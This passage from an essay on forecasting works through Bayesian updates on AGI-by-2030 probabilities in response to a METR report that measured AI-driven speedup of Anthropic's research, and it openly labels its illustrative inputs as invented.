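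The company was less firm in private than in its August denial. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the risk report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with these figures but gave outsiders little idea of how close the figure was to 2.

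### How far to trust the measurement

METR is a more reliable source than Anthropic on this question. It isn't paid for the answer, its staff saw data that outsiders can't see, and thezvi says that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the report doesn't just repeat what they already believed. METR had also criticized Anthropic's evidence before, concluding in May that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions (METR, 2026).

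Anthropic chose what the public could see, though. It was about to sell shares in what could be the biggest stock offering ever, and it may have wanted investors to read that its models are improving twice as fast. Amodei's call for a slowdown is also more persuasive if AI is accelerating. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic could easily have shown more acceleration in that report if it had mainly wanted to look fast.

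The measurement itself is a bigger problem, because benchmarks cover tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report some disagreement within METR's team. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists much the same limitations but still thinks the central finding is significant.

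In this example, the forecaster gives even odds that the measurement is sound, meaning that AI really has sped Anthropic up by about 1.7 times. They might trust the doubling of the AECI more, but the update also depends on AI's share, which METR offered as a guess.

### Choosing a Bayes factor

The forecaster compares two hypotheses. On the fast one, AI is already speeding up AI research a lot and will go on doing so as it improves. On the slow one, AI helps, but progress stays closer to its old pace. The calculation needs these inputs:

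| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fast hypothesis before the report | 20% | Invented |
| Chance of a speedup this large if the fast hypothesis is true | 40% | Invented |
| Chance of a speedup this large if the slow hypothesis is true | 4% | Borrowed from Kokotajlo's model |
| Chance that the measurement is sound | 50% | Invented |
| Chance of the same result from an unsound measurement, on either hypothesis | 20% | Invented |
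| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if the fast hypothesis is true | 55% | Invented |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if the slow hypothesis is true | 5% | Invented |

If we trust the measurement completely, the Bayes factor is 0.40/0.04, or 10. Prior odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, so the probability of the fast hypothesis rises from 20% to 71%.

The 4% is only an approximate probability for the speedup under the slow hypothesis. It came from Kokotajlo's whole model, which includes fast futures as well as slow ones, and the group said "less than 4%". If the speedup had only a 2% probability under the slow hypothesis, the Bayes factor would be 20 and the updated probability would be 83%.

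Now halve the trust. If the measurement is unsound, METR would have reported a speedup like this 20% of the time whichever hypothesis is true, so in that case the report says nothing about which one is right. The chance of seeing the report is then

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 on the fast hypothesis

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12 on the slow one

and the Bayes factor is 2.5. The fast hypothesis rises from 20% to 38%, little more than half of 71%. Most of the evidence against the slow hypothesis came from how rarely it would produce such a speedup, and a faulty measurement can produce one at any time.

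The result also depends on the assumption that an unsound measurement would come out this high 20% of the time. If the figure is 4%, the forecaster reaches 58%, and if it is 40%, the forecaster reaches 31%. Someone who suspects that the AECI exaggerates recent progress should use a figure near 40%.

To return to AGI, the forecaster weights the last two rows of the table by the new probabilities. Before the report, this gives 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.05, which is the 15% they started with. Afterwards it gives 24% with half trust, or 41% with complete trust. Here are three forecasters who agree about everything except how likely the fast hypothesis was to begin with (the three priors are invented):

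| Forecaster | Fast hypothesis before | After, with complete trust | After, with half trust | AGI by the end of 2030, before | AGI by the end of 2030, after, with half trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 34% | 12% | 8% | 11% |
| Forecaster in the example | 20% | 71% | 38% | 15% | 24% |
| Believer in fast progress | 50% | 91% | 71% | 30% | 41% |

A sceptic who gives the estimate half trust moves by only three points, and such a small move need not be a sign of stubbornness. With complete trust, the sceptic should be at 22% for AGI, still far below the believer.

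Tadepalli's argument changes the Bayes factor in a different way. If the speedup from AI is really about 1.4 times, a speedup that size could occur fairly often under the slow hypothesis. If we give that a 20% chance (another invented number) and keep the other inputs the same, the half-trust Bayes factor falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The forecaster then raises the probability of the fast hypothesis from 20% to 27%, and the probability of AGI from 15% to 19%.

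### Pooling without counting METR twice

The forecaster may also want to include Metaculus and the LEAP experts. The latest figures from both predate METR's report, so it makes sense to pool them with the forecaster's original 15% before applying the new evidence. Metaculus's percentiles imply roughly a 31% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The LEAP experts gave about 20% by 2039, so suppose they would give 8% for 2030. With half the weight on the forecaster's 15% and a quarter on each group (the 8% and the weights are invented), the log-odds pool is 16%. The forecaster multiplied their own odds of AGI by about 1.8 in response to METR's report, and doing the same to the pooled odds gives 25%. A forecaster whose 15% already took both groups into account should skip this step.

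The AI Futures update needs more care because it names METR's report as its biggest single source. If METR's 1.7 is wrong, the February 2027 date in the table of methods is wrong too. The methods that don't use that number mostly rely on other data from Anthropic, such as its automation graph and its employees' estimates. If the forecaster in the example treated the update as a second, independent Bayes factor of 10, the two factors together would raise the probability of the fast hypothesis from 20% to 96%, even though nobody had measured anything new between November 5 and November 10.

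The update still adds some things METR's report lacks, including a model of how automation feeds back into progress and the judgement of people who have thought about it for years. Suppose the forecaster gives the group's 59% an invented weight of 0.1 in log-odds. Their forecast rises from 25% to 28%. The weight of 0.36 that an unrelated report received earlier would raise it to 36%, but most of the extra eight points would come from counting METR again. Christiano and others who spoke up that month had read the same report, so the forecaster should discount their agreement similarly.

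No before-and-after figures were found for Metaculus or any prediction market, so it is unclear whether their forecasts moved in the weeks after the report. If Metaculus did jump in November, its members were probably reacting to METR as well. A forecaster who has already used the report could take a jump as a hint that others found the report convincing, but should adjust their own forecast very little in response.

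### Checking the size of the move

The forecaster's probability has risen from 15% to 28% in a month. The square of that change is 0.017, about 13% of the total squared movement they should expect between now and 2030. This revision is large for one month but not alarming.

A better check is to ask what they would have done if METR had found nothing unusual. On the half-trust numbers, they should have expected a report like the real one with a probability of 16%, and any weaker result should have lowered their forecast for AGI from 15% to about 13%:

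0.16 × 0.24 + 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.15

If they would have stayed at 15% after a weaker result, they should not have gone up to 24% after a stronger one. If they trusted the report completely, a weaker result should have lowered their forecast to about 12%.

Lifland's revision is much larger. If "about 2030" means the middle of that year, his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was 3.6 years away before the revision. Afterwards it was at most 1.1 years away, taking the end of 2027 as the latest possible date. On the logarithmic scale, the square of that change is at least 1.3. A forecaster with a spread of 0.9 should expect squared changes to total only 0.81 before the milestone arrives. Lifland may have had a much wider distribution, and one surprising result can justify a very large move. If neither explains the change, he either moved too far in November or should have moved sooner.

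### Whether readers should have moved earlier

thezvi favours the view that people should have moved sooner. He made only minor changes after METR's report because he had already made the major ones, and he asks what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. People who made big revisions were probably right to, he thinks, but they were correcting a failure to revise months earlier. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures supports him. It has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year, much the same date as the AI Futures Project got with METR's help.

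The best reply is that it was sensible not to fully believe company claims until an outside group such as METR had checked them. In May METR had found one of Anthropic's surveys nearly useless as evidence, and in August Anthropic was still telling the public that the speedup was less than 2. The scores for the newest internal models, which raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, weren't public.

But a forecaster can discount the claims without ignoring them. Suppose that in September the forecaster had given Anthropic's own figures a 25% chance of being sound (an invented number), with the other inputs as before. The Bayes factor would have been about 1.6, which would have raised the probability of the fast hypothesis from 20% to 28%, and of AGI by the end of 2030 from 15% to 19%. METR's report would then have raised the forecaster's trust in the figures from 25% to 50%, and the two probabilities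 to 38% and 24%. This forecaster ends with the same probabilities as one who started reading in November, but makes nearly half of the update two months earlier.

On these numbers, thezvi is right about anyone who was still at 15% in October after reading Anthropic's figures. He is less convincing about people who made a second, similar update in November, because an outside check that could have failed is evidence even when it confirms a company's claims. If the 50% held by the believer in the table already included Anthropic's claims, the smaller factor of 1.6 applies to them too. That puts them at 62% on the fast hypothesis and 36% on AGI by the end of 2030, five points below the figure in the table.
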